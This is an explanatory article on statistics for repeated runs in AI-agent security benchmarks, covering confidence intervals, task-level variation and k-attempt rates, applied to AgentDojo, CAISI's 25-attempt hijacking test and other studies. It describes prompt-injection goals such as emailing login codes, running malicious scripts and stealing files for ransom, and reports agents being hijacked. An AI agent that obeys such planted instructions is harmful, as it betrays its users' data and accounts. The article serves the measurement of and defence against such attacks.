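# Repeated runs and stratification in agent evaluations: why a single run can mislead about exploitation rates

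## What an exploitation rate measures, and what one run can tell

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a command line. It works through a task in several steps and reads what the tools return. The user's instructions and the data from the tools reach the model as a single stream of text, so an outsider who can plant text in that data can try to give the agent orders. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. They measure how often it works by staging attacks in a simulated setting and counting the successes. The count depends partly on chance, because the same agent, facing the same task and attack twice, may resist once and comply once.

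*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated workspace with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. In one test, the user asks the agent how many appointments there are today, and the data the agent reads to answer contains an instruction to email a security code to a stranger. When the agent has finished, a short program, the scorer, compares the workspace before and after to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred a program to a second language model as judge because an attack that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

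AgentDojo has four such settings. Within each, every user task is paired with every attacker goal, for a total of 629 pairs across 97 tasks and 27 goals. The headline figure is the share of pairs in which the attacker succeeded. Researchers still use AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, used it to test guard models that screen an agent's tool calls before they run.

A *run* is one complete execution of an agent on one task, from start to scored outcome. The *configuration* is everything the evaluator holds fixed: the model and its settings, the tools, any safeguards, the task, and the attack. A *run condition* is a feature that can differ between runs and may affect their outcomes, such as the type of task, whether the model's reasoning mode is on, or a service failure halfway through. The task is part of the configuration, but its type can also be a run condition because the evaluator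 varies the task across a suite. Runs that share a run condition form a *stratum*, and an evaluator who stratifies calculates a separate rate for each stratum.

The *exploitation rate* is the share of runs in which a specified exploit happens. Its meaning depends on whether the agent is the victim or the attacker. When the agent is the victim, as in the calendar test, the exploitation rate is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In other evaluations, the agent is the attacker. For example, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how often each of four language models broke into the same deliberately vulnerable server in 100 runs.

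An attack success rate counts completed hijacks, so it doesn't quite measure resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Their explanation is that a weak model often follows the hidden instruction but fails to complete the attacker's task. The scorer records that run as a failed attack.

### Why the same test can end differently

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token; at zero, the decoder always picks that token. Because the draw uses pseudo-random numbers, it is repeatable in principle. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), repeating it requires the same model weights,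 exactly the same input text, and the same decoding settings, random-number generator state and numerical environment on the machine.

Commercial services do not give reproducible output even at temperature zero. Erdem cites Anthropic's documentation, which warns that results at that setting will not be fully deterministic, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same of language-model services generally. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition. A server that processes many users' requests together adds in an order that depends on the size of the group. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting difference in the last bit can swap the two leading tokens when their scores nearly tie. In a passage that the programmer Simon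 Willison quotes, Thinking Machines gives varying server load as the primary reason for the nondeterminism.

Output can also vary for other reasons. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies the differences that arise when a server reuses stored work from an earlier request, sending every request alone so that grouping could not vary. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect output. An evaluator who rents a model over the internet controls none of these factors. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a random seed usually cannot remove such variation on a managed service, though someone who hosts the model can remove some of it.

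The agent's environment also varies. Web pages change, tool calls sometimes time out, and the software that turns the model's text into actions may retry or give up. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recorded tool outputs and frozen snapshots. AgentDojo already comes close to this because its tools read invented data from a simulated state, so their outputs should differ mainly because the agent has called them differently.

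Small differences then grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. For one model at its usual temperature, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature zero they still diverged, but later, with a median split at the 56th token. In one temperature-zero pair, the first 93 tokens matched before the runs phrased a thought differently. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it.

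These agents were repairing software with no attacker present, so applying the finding to exploitation rates is an inference. It seems a modest one, because an agent that opens a different file may never read the planted instruction, or may read it later in its work with different text around it.

### Three reasons to repeat a run

Evaluators repeat runs for different purposes, which call for different calculations. Often they want a precise estimate of how often an attack succeeds under a given configuration. They calculate the share of runs in which it succeeds and an interval around that share, which narrows as they add runs.

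An average cannot show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose an attack succeeds in half of all runs across ten tasks. It may succeed half the time on every task, or always on five tasks and never on the other five. In the second case the agent is perfectly predictable, and an engineer can look for what the five tasks where the attack succeeds have in common. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator has to repeat each task and report results by task, such as the attack's success rate on each one or the share of tasks on which every run ended the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues use a related measure for programming success, pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed.

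An attacker who can easily resend a malicious email needs only one success. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes this argument against relying on single attempts. For such an attacker, the fitting summary is the *k-attempt rate*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the ten-task example, the single-attempt rate is 50% whether attacks succeed half the time on every task, or always on five tasks and never on the other five. With five independent attempts at each task, the k-attempt rate would be about 97% in the first case and exactly 50% in the second.

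If a paper reports only "five runs per task", the reader therefore still needs to know what its writers did with those runs.

### Intervals for a proportion

If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People commonly misread the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they have. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this misreading. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which the usual textbook interval relies on.

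That textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share p̂, with the standard error estimated as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for n runs. It works badly when runs are few or the rate is near zero. If none of ten runs ends in an exploit, p̂ and the estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and wrongly implies that the true rate is known to be zero. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, found that even when averaged over all possible true rates, the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate only 64% of the time with five observations and 92% with a hundred.

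The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. Take any candidate for the true rate, work out the standard error which that candidate would imply, and keep the candidate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The interval consists of all the candidates kept. Solving for its two ends gives

( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

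where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The midpoint moves from p̂ towards one half, strongly when n is small, and the ends cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the same formula and cites Agresti and Coull's recommendation of it for virtually all sample sizes and rates.

Even a hundred runs leave considerable uncertainty about the exploitation rate. Erdem correctly puts the half-width of the Wilson interval for 100 runs at about 10 percentage points when the observed rate is near 50%. For an observed rate of 5%, Erdem's figure of about 3 points is too small, because the formula gives an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%.

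The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities where Wilson's uses a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate that would produce the observed result or a lower one 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the true rate that would produce the observed result or a higher one 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than necessary. Agresti and Coull found that with 15 observations it contained the true rate 98% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for Wilson's. Both they and Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's for that reason.

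Wilson's interval can be unreliable when the true exploitation rate is close to zero, as one hopes it is for a well-defended agent. At certain very low true rates, its coverage drops to about 84%, and adding runs only moves these rates closer to zero. The misses there occur when an experiment happens to include an exploit, which puts the whole interval above the true rate and makes the agent look more exploitable than it is. When the agent is the victim and the concern is a false claim of safety, this error is more tolerable than underestimating the rate.

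### What a clean record allows one to claim

When none of n runs ends in an exploit, the lower limit of both intervals is zero. Agresti and Coull give the upper limit as z²/(n + z²) for Wilson and 1 − 0.025^(1/n) for Clopper-Pearson. These formulas give the following upper limits for different numbers of runs.

| Runs, all without an exploit | Wilson upper limit | Clopper-Pearson upper limit | One-sided 95% upper limit (exact) |
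|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.99% |

A single clean run is compatible with an attack that succeeds 39 times out of 40. Ten clean runs are weaker evidence than they look, since an agent that falls for the attack three times in ten would produce them in almost 3% of experiments. It takes about fifty clean runs to bring the upper limit on the rate down to a level most people would call low, and even then the attack could still succeed one time in fifteen.

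A single exploited run supports a firmer claim than a clean run does, but only that the exploit can happen under this configuration. It is just as uninformative about the rate, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for one exploit in one run extends from 2.5% to 100%.

When only an upper bound is needed, a one-sided limit can put the whole 5% of permitted error on the upper side. After n clean runs, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. With this limit, 299 clean runs are enough to place the rate below 1%, hence the round figure of 300. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit requires 368. Either convention is defensible, but they differ by about seventy runs, which is a reason to state which one a claim uses.

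All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability of ending in an exploit. Agent evaluations can easily violate this assumption. A service outage can spoil several runs at once. AgentDojo's 629 pairs draw on only 97 user tasks, so pairs that share a task may well have the same outcome. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, with little data, neither the textbook confidence interval nor its standard correction for grouping reached nominal coverage.

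Unequal probabilities across tasks matter most when no run contains an exploit. Suppose that 300 runs without an exploit consist of ten runs on each of 30 tasks. The 1% upper bound then applies to the average rate across the tasks. For any single task, ten runs without an exploit are still consistent with a rate of 30%.

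## How far an agent's score moves when nothing is changed

A benchmark total combines runs on many tasks, so a lucky run on one task can offset an unlucky run on another. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much the total still varies by chance. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project and automated tests check whether it has succeeded. They tested Qwen3-32B, a variant of it fine-tuned for coding (DeepSWE-preview), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. These were the researchers' own minimal scaffold and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. Each combination was tested at the recommended temperature and at zero, which made twelve agents. Each agent went through all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000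 runs in total. A full repetition of an experiment, such as one pass through the 500 tasks, is called a *batch* here, although many papers, including theirs, call it a run.

The best and worst of the ten batches differed by 2.2 percentage points for the steadiest of the twelve agents. They differed by 6.0 points for the least steady, Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold at temperature zero, which scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. A researcher who ran only one batch could have reported any of these scores. The gap between best and worst tends to widen with more batches, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues cite another group that found a median of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

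Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. The standard deviation was higher in some pairings, but ten batches are too few to show that a temperature of zero increases the variation. DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold also solved fewer tasks at zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature. An evaluator who chooses zero to get repeatable scores will therefore see little benefit, and may test a noticeably different agent from the one people use.

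Results on individual tasks varied far more between runs than the total scores did. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average at its recommended temperature, and its scores in ten batches all fell between 31.6% and 37.0%. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that at least one of five attempts would succeed on 52.9% of tasks, while all five would succeed on only 15.5%. Five attempts would therefore include both a success and a failure on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, that share was 27.1%.

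The introduction and conclusion of their paper mistakenly give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. In the detailed results, 24.9 points is the largest gain from a single attempt to the best of five, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The largest gap between best case and worst case is at least 37.4 points, the figure for DeepSWE-preview.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators run each task several times, report the best-of-k and all-of-k rates next to the average, and work out in advance how many batches a comparison needs. If two agents' batch scores both have standard deviation σ and their true scores differ by Δ, an evaluator needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² batches per agent to detect the difference in 80% of experiments at the 5% significance level. With the median σ of 1.5 points, that is 2 batches per agent for a difference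 of 5 points, 9 for 2 points, and 36 for 1 point. The formula only works if the evaluator already knows σ. A team with two batches can barely estimate its own σ, so it can rely on the small batch counts only if it takes σ from a similar experiment.

These runs had no attacker, so their results, too, bear on exploitation rates only by inference. The spreads may well differ in size for exploitation rates, since the success rate of an attack that almost never or almost always works varies less by chance than a task success rate of 34%. The statistical reasoning still applies, because it holds for any yes-or-no outcome.

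### Variation between tasks and within them

Suppose that a run on task i ends in an exploit with probability pᵢ, and that these probabilities average p̄ across the tasks. The outcome of one run on a randomly chosen task has variance p̄(1 − p̄), which splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variation within tasks, which arises because the same task can end differently from run to run. It is zero if each task ends the same way on every run. The variance of the pᵢ is the variation between tasks, which is zero if all tasks are equally exploitable. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the between-task share of the total variation. Bjarnason and colleagues cite work by Mustahsan and colleagues that proposes ρ as a measure of how stable agent evaluations are.

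For example, a benchmark might have 50 tasks on which the agent is the victim, with an attack that never works on 25 of them and works with probability 0.4 on the other 25. The average rate p̄ is then 0.2 and the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance within each task is 0 for the safe tasks and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the vulnerable ones, which averages to 0.12. The remaining 0.04 is variance between tasks, so ρ is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

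The uncertainty in the measured rate depends on what the evaluator wants it to describe. If the evaluator wants the rate on exactly these 50 tasks, for instance to find out whether a new safeguard has lowered it, only the variation within tasks matters, and m runs per task give a standard error of √(0.12/(50m)). If the evaluator treats the 50 tasks as a sample of all those the agent could face, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, and the standard error becomes √(0.04/50 + 0.12/(50m)).

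| Runs per task | Standard error for these 50 tasks | Standard error for tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

Running each task five times instead of once cuts the error by more than half for the fixed set of tasks and by a little over a third for tasks in general. Further runs hardly reduce the error for tasks in general, because 2.8 points of it come from having only 50 tasks.

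Survey statisticians express the same result through the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This is the ratio of the variance for tasks in general to the variance calculated by treating all 50m runs as independent. With five runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so 250 runs give the same precision as 125 independent ones. Adding more runs per task can never raise that equivalent number above 50/0.25 = 200.

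An evaluator who treats the 250 runs as independent gets a standard error of 2.5 points. That is too small for tasks in general, where the standard error is 3.6 points, and too large for the fixed set, where it is 2.2. With one run per task, the design effect is 1, so the ordinary formula or a Wilson interval applies for tasks in general. Running each of many tasks once is therefore a sound way to estimate an average, provided that the tasks are a fair sample and not near-copies of one another.

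A single batch is much worse at showing which tasks are vulnerable. In the example, it would contain about ten exploited tasks, and the other 15 vulnerable tasks would look like the 25 safe ones. After five runs, a vulnerable task still has a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance of never having been exploited, so about two of the 25 would still look safe. More runs also don't correct errors that recur in every run. If the scorer misses a certain kind of exploit, or the attack is weaker than a determined attacker's would be, even a thousand runs will give a precise estimate that understates the risk.

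The coding experiment gives a rough estimate of ρ. If all 500 tasks had the same 34.4% chance of success, batch scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was 1.5. Repeated batches on the same tasks vary only because of variation within tasks, so this variation makes up about (1.5/2.1)², or half, of the total, and ρ is about 0.5. The same calculation for the other eleven agents gives values from below 0.1 to about 0.8. These estimates are rough because each agent had only ten batches, but they suggest that one cannot assume a standard value of ρ even on a single benchmark.

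If an agent runs once on each of n fixed tasks and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of its score across repeats is at most √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n), where p̄ is the mean rate across tasks. This limit holds because variation within tasks cannot exceed the total variation. For a rate near 50%, the limit is 2.2 percentage points with 500 tasks, 7.1 with 50, and 15.8 with ten. Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to become noisier as agents take on longer tasks, because early differences have more time to grow. They did not test this, and it may be right for single tasks. But even if every task became a coin toss, the standard deviation over 500 tasks would be only 2.2 points unless something disturbed many runs at once.

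### Security benchmarks that repeated some of their runs

Several security studies that test attacks on agents have repeated part of their experiments. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested command-line agents such as Codex and Claude Code on tasks that come with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and reference files. The attacker's material is in the skill or the files around it, while the user's request is harmless. They ran each of 155 cases once per agent, then repeated a stratified subset of 60 cases to assess how much random behaviour affects the results. For the full set, run-to-run chance can produce a standard deviation of at most 4.0 points.

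That variation is small enough to support the main contrast, between Claude Code with Opus-4.6 and the other eight pairings of agent and model. Claude Code with Opus-4.6 had an attack success rate of 15.5%, and the others all had rates of at least 33.5%. But the variation is too large to rank Codex with GPT-5.5 (41.8%) against Codex with GPT-5.4 (44.5%).

The rate for each kind of risk is based on only 25 to 27 cases. Attacks that redirected execution through tampered software succeeded in 3 of 26 cases (11.5%) with GPT-5.5 and 8 of 26 (30.8%) with GPT-5.4, both in Codex. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is easier to exploit in this way, because with so few cases the 19-point difference has a standard error of up to 11 points.

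Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, repeated a much larger share of their experiment. They attacked trading systems in which several language-model agents jointly decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. Some attacks planted false news or hidden instructions in what the agents read, and others tampered with one agent's prompt or input. The attack success rate is the share of days on which the decision switched to the one the attacker wanted, counting only days when the undisturbed system had decided otherwise. Most of the main results use one decision for each of 305 asset-days (five assets on 61 trading days). Na and colleagues then re-ran 31 cells, each a combination of attack, target and system design, three times on 50 asset-days at temperature zero.

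The pooled standard deviation was about 4.5 points. This is close to what we would expect from the coding results, since 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 1.5 × √10 = 4.7 points on 50. The match is partly luck, because the pooled figure averages over groups with different spreads. The standard deviation was 6.9 points for attacks aimed at particular roles in the trading system and 3.6 points for the comparison of system architectures.

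The ranking of the cells hardly changed in these re-runs, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between repetitions. Among the attacks on particular roles, the one on the risk manager, the agent with the final say, came first every time. Rates in single cells were less stable, with six cells having a standard deviation above 5 points and about one in ten pairs of repetitions differing by more than 11 points. Na and colleagues therefore advise reading differences of a few points as no more than indicative. In their main results, for example, when the attacker wanted the system to buy, hidden instructions succeeded 24.0% of the time and false news 19.1%, a difference that was not significant in their own test.

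The 4.5 points cannot be attributed to model noise alone. Na and colleagues did not fix the random choice of which news items and posts to poison, so the attacks that poison them differed between repetitions. They also kept the list of eligible days from a single undisturbed run. A second undisturbed run would probably have produced a somewhat different list, and on some days the decision might have moved to the attacker's choice without an attack. A success rate defined this way counts such days as successes, and the re-runs give no way to count them.

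Scores move more when they are based on fewer tasks. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an impostor, played by a language model, can talk a personal agent into sending money or giving away passwords over many turns of conversation. The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and the main results use one run of each. To check those results, He and colleagues repeated two small groups of tasks three times with each of three models. The standard deviations for these six combinations ranged from 0.0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The published figures are consistent with groups of about ten and six tasks, where one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 or 17 points.

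He and colleagues conclude that totals over the full task set are stable. They did not re-run the full set to confirm this, but a rough calculation supports it. If the remaining tasks vary about as much as those in the six cells, the rate over the 160 Chinese tasks should have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Rates on those tasks ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% across the untrained models, so variation of this size would leave most of the ranking unchanged, but it could change which model ranks first. He and colleagues describe GPT-6, at 16.9%, as the most resistant of these models, but GPT-5.4 was at 18.1%, a difference of two tasks out of 160. Their explanation of the variation is also doubtful, because they attribute it solely to the impostor's changing dialogue. The agent under attack is also a language model and can answer the same message differently.

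*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which an agent acts on a genuine tool result from another task, which might reach it through a cache or a recovery mechanism. No planted instruction is involved. In the paper's illustration, an agent that should cancel one customer order receives the status of a different order and cancels that one instead. The paper reports the share of trials that ended in such an error, and most of these rates are based on ten trials. The table shows the results of extending four fixed configurations to thirty trials, with 95% Wilson intervals.

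| Model and setting | 10 trials | 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, email | 80% (49% to 94%) | 93% (79% to 98%) |
| GPT-5.5, calendar | 100% (72% to 100%) | 100% (89% to 100%) |
| GPT-5.5, file sharing | 70% (40% to 89%) | 87% (70% to 95%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max, file sharing | 0% (0% to 28%) | 7% (2% to 21%) |

High rates stayed high and the low one stayed low, as Zhi and colleagues point out, although one estimate rose by 17 points. The Qwen3.8-Max result is more instructive. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe that model as rejecting this kind of replayed result in file sharing, based on error-free records, but thirty trials produced two errors. Ten error-free trials had not ruled out occasional errors. The model is still far more resistant than GPT-5.5, but "rarely fooled" would have been more accurate than wording that implies it is never fooled.

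In these studies, most of the large contrasts either survived repetition or were too big for run-to-run chance to explain. The problems were in small cells and narrow margins. With about 150 tasks, a difference counts as large if it exceeds roughly 11 points, because run-to-run chance would produce such a difference between two equally exploitable agents in at most about 5% of comparisons. A single batch of that size is enough to support claims about larger differences on the same tasks, and running five would waste money. It is not enough for a claim about one cell or about a margin of two or three points.

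### Estimating a spread from three repetitions

Three batches give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, because the average comes from the same three scores and leaves only two independent deviations. If batch scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Two of the cells that He and colleagues repeated had an observed standard deviation of 5.8 points, for which the interval would be 3 to 36 points. Ten batches give a much narrower interval. For the median standard deviation of 1.5 points in the coding experiment, it is 1.0 to 2.7 points.

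The errors also tend toward underestimation. With three batches, the observed standard deviation is less than half the true one in 22% of experiments, and more than double the true one in under 2%. An evaluator who repeats an experiment three times to check its stability is therefore much more likely to greatly underestimate the variation than to greatly overestimate it.

Na and colleagues recognise the problem and draw conclusions only about their cells as a group. They calculated the pooled figure from 30 cells, after excluding one in which the attack nearly always succeeded. Each cell contributes two independent deviations, and the total of sixty is enough to estimate the typical spread fairly well. The estimate is less useful to a reader interested in one particular cell, because that cell may be much noisier than the typical one.

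An observed spread of zero needs the same caution. In one cell of the impostor study, where GPT-5.4 was the agent under attack, the attack success rate was 33.3% in all three repetitions. A cell of six tasks would have the same average rate if the attack always worked on one task, worked half the time on two, and never worked on the other three. The true standard deviation between batches would then be 12 points, but three batches would still give identical totals about one time in six. The total can also stay the same when the attack succeeds on different tasks in each batch, so an evaluator who wants to claim stability has to compare the outcomes task by task.

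Rates of 0% or 100% show no spread for a different reason, because every trial had the same outcome. GPT-5.5 made the error in all 30 calendar trials that Zhi and colleagues ran. The true rate could still be lower, since the interval reaches down to 89%, just as a result of no errors would not prove a true rate of zero.

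## One hijacking attack tried 25 times

AgentDojo gives an attacker one try at each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal. In January 2025, CAISI published an experiment that gave the attacker 25 tries, and the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Newer models have since replaced it, so neither percentage describes current agents. The increase is still relevant because a simple calculation predicts a rise to almost 100%, and that calculation fails for a reason that applies to any test with repeated attempts.

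### How CAISI set up the test

AgentDojo's four environments simulate office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. The office environment pairs 40 user tasks with 6 attacker goals, and the other three are smaller. Reaching a goal takes the agent between one and twenty steps. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, their success depended heavily on the goal. In the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, they succeeded 92% of the time. One travel goal was to make the agent book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. No attack achieved both, though the agent often did one of them.

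CAISI repaired faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and added more damaging goals, such as running an untrusted program and stealing files in bulk. It also needed better attacks, because the strongest existing one worked only 11% of the time in the office environment. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of that environment's user tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

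For the experiment with repeated attempts, CAISI chose five attacker goals:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a login code to a stranger
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- stealing and deleting the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, then demanding a ransom

With one attempt, the average success rate over the five goals was 57%. CAISI shows the rate for each goal in a chart and describes the differences only in words. The rate was well above 57% for some goals, such as the malicious script, and much lower for others, such as the file theft. CAISI warns against dismissing the file theft because of its low rate, since a single success would do far more harm than a stray email. The 57% average doesn't reflect this difference in harm because it gives every goal equal weight.

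CAISI then attempted each attack 25 times. The average rose to 80%, and the rates for individual goals also changed significantly.

The post does not define success over 25 attempts, but its argument only makes sense if one success is enough, which makes the 80% a k-attempt rate. It also omits the number of user tasks behind each goal, the model's temperature and any confidence intervals. Readers cannot calculate an interval themselves without the number of scenarios (CAISI's word for a user task paired with an attacker goal). If the 80% came from independent scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval would be 71% to 87% with 100 scenarios and 58% to 92% with 20.

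### Why 25 attempts did not reach 100%

Suppose that each attempt at a given scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The k-attempt rate is the probability that this does not happen:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion. If every scenario had a 57% chance of ending in a hijack on each attempt, CAISI would have measured a rate of practically 100% after 25 attempts. Instead, about a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 25.

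The mistake is to put an average into a formula that holds for a single scenario. As p increases, the k-attempt rate rises steeply and then flattens out. Its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), is never positive, so the curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes above it. Two scenarios with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have five-attempt rates of 41% and almost 100%, which average 70%. If both had a probability of 0.5, the average would be 97%, as in the earlier ten-task example.

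Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of scenarios. With more than one attempt, the average k-attempt rate for a given average probability is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Differences between scenarios lower it because further attempts add nothing where the attacker has already succeeded and little where the attack rarely works.

The shortfall therefore shows that some scenarios are much harder to hijack than others, and it allows a rough estimate of how many. A scenario with a success probability of at least 10% has at most a 0.9²⁵, or 7%, chance of withstanding 25 attempts. If all the scenarios were like that, no more than 7% would have remained unbroken on average. For 20% to remain unbroken, at least 14% of scenarios must have had a success probability below 10%. This estimate treats CAISI's 80% as exact, although the true figure could easily be a few points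 higher or lower.

The two averages cannot show whether the resistant scenarios are immune or only hard to break. The attack might never work on a fifth of the scenarios and work on 71% of attempts on the rest, or it might work on 2% of attempts on a third of them and 84.5% on the others. Either mixture gives 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. An engineer would want to know which it is, which would require CAISI to publish the number of successes in each scenario.

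Dependence between attempts could produce the same shortfall. If CAISI made all 25 attempts at a scenario in quick succession, a shared condition, such as the state of the server, may have made their outcomes more alike than those of independent attempts. Even if all 25 failed, attempts at the same scenario might succeed on another day.

The experiment also doesn't show how far repetition can make up for a weak attack, because CAISI repeated attacks from its new, stronger set. If the older attack had an 11% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be 95%, but differences between scenarios would lower that figure too, perhaps by a lot.

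### Estimating the rate from a limited number of runs

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n runs of a scenario ended in an exploit. The obvious estimate substitutes c/n for p in the formula. This estimate is too low on average, again because the curve is concave. When c/n is below p, the estimate falls by more than it rises when c/n is above p by the same amount.

A better method is to imagine picking k of the n runs at random and to ask how often the selection would include at least one exploit. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no exploit. The estimate is

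1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any k of the runs are a fair sample of k attempts, and this formula averages over all such samples. It is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true k-attempt rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to 2021 work by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

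Suppose that one of ten runs ends in an exploit and the evaluator wants the five-attempt rate. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, C(9, 5) = 126 leave out the exploited run, so the unbiased estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the true probability were 0.1, 41% would be the correct rate, but the evaluator would also see no exploits in 35% of ten-run experiments and estimate 0%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the unbiased estimate would be 41%, while putting the observed rate into the formula would give only 35%.

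The method needs at least k runs, and more runs make the estimate more precise. With exactly k, the estimate for a scenario can only be 0% or 100%. In the example with p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the five-attempt estimate is 49 points with five runs and 33 points with ten. An average over 50 such scenarios would have a standard deviation of about 7 points with five runs each and under 5 with ten. The same runs also give the rate for every smaller number of attempts. CAISI's 25 attempts per attack could have given the rate for every number of attempts from one to 25, but the post reports only the rates for one and 25.

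The estimated probability that all k attempts succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is now the number of successful runs. This estimate has the same advantage over raising the observed success rate to the kth power. For an agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten, it gives 50% for five successes in a row, compared with 59% from 0.9⁵.

In security benchmarks, "success" in this second formula can mean that the agent stayed secure, as it does in *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 14 models five times on each task, in scenarios where poisoned documents, impostors or other agents might lead the agent to break a security rule. Subtracting the score from one gives the k-attempt attack success rate, because the attacker fails only if the agent stays secure every time. If an agent stayed secure in four of five runs, the estimated chance of three secure runs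 in a row is C(4, 3)/C(5, 3) = 40%, so an attacker with three attempts has an estimated 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

Aleksandrov and colleagues base their main finding on the single-attempt rate, which rose from 26.9% to 41.1% when a simulated user took part in the conversation. Their Wilson intervals treat the runs as independent, but the runs cover only 35 tasks, so the intervals can be much too narrow when applied to tasks beyond these 35.

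### Predicting the rate for more attempts than anyone has run

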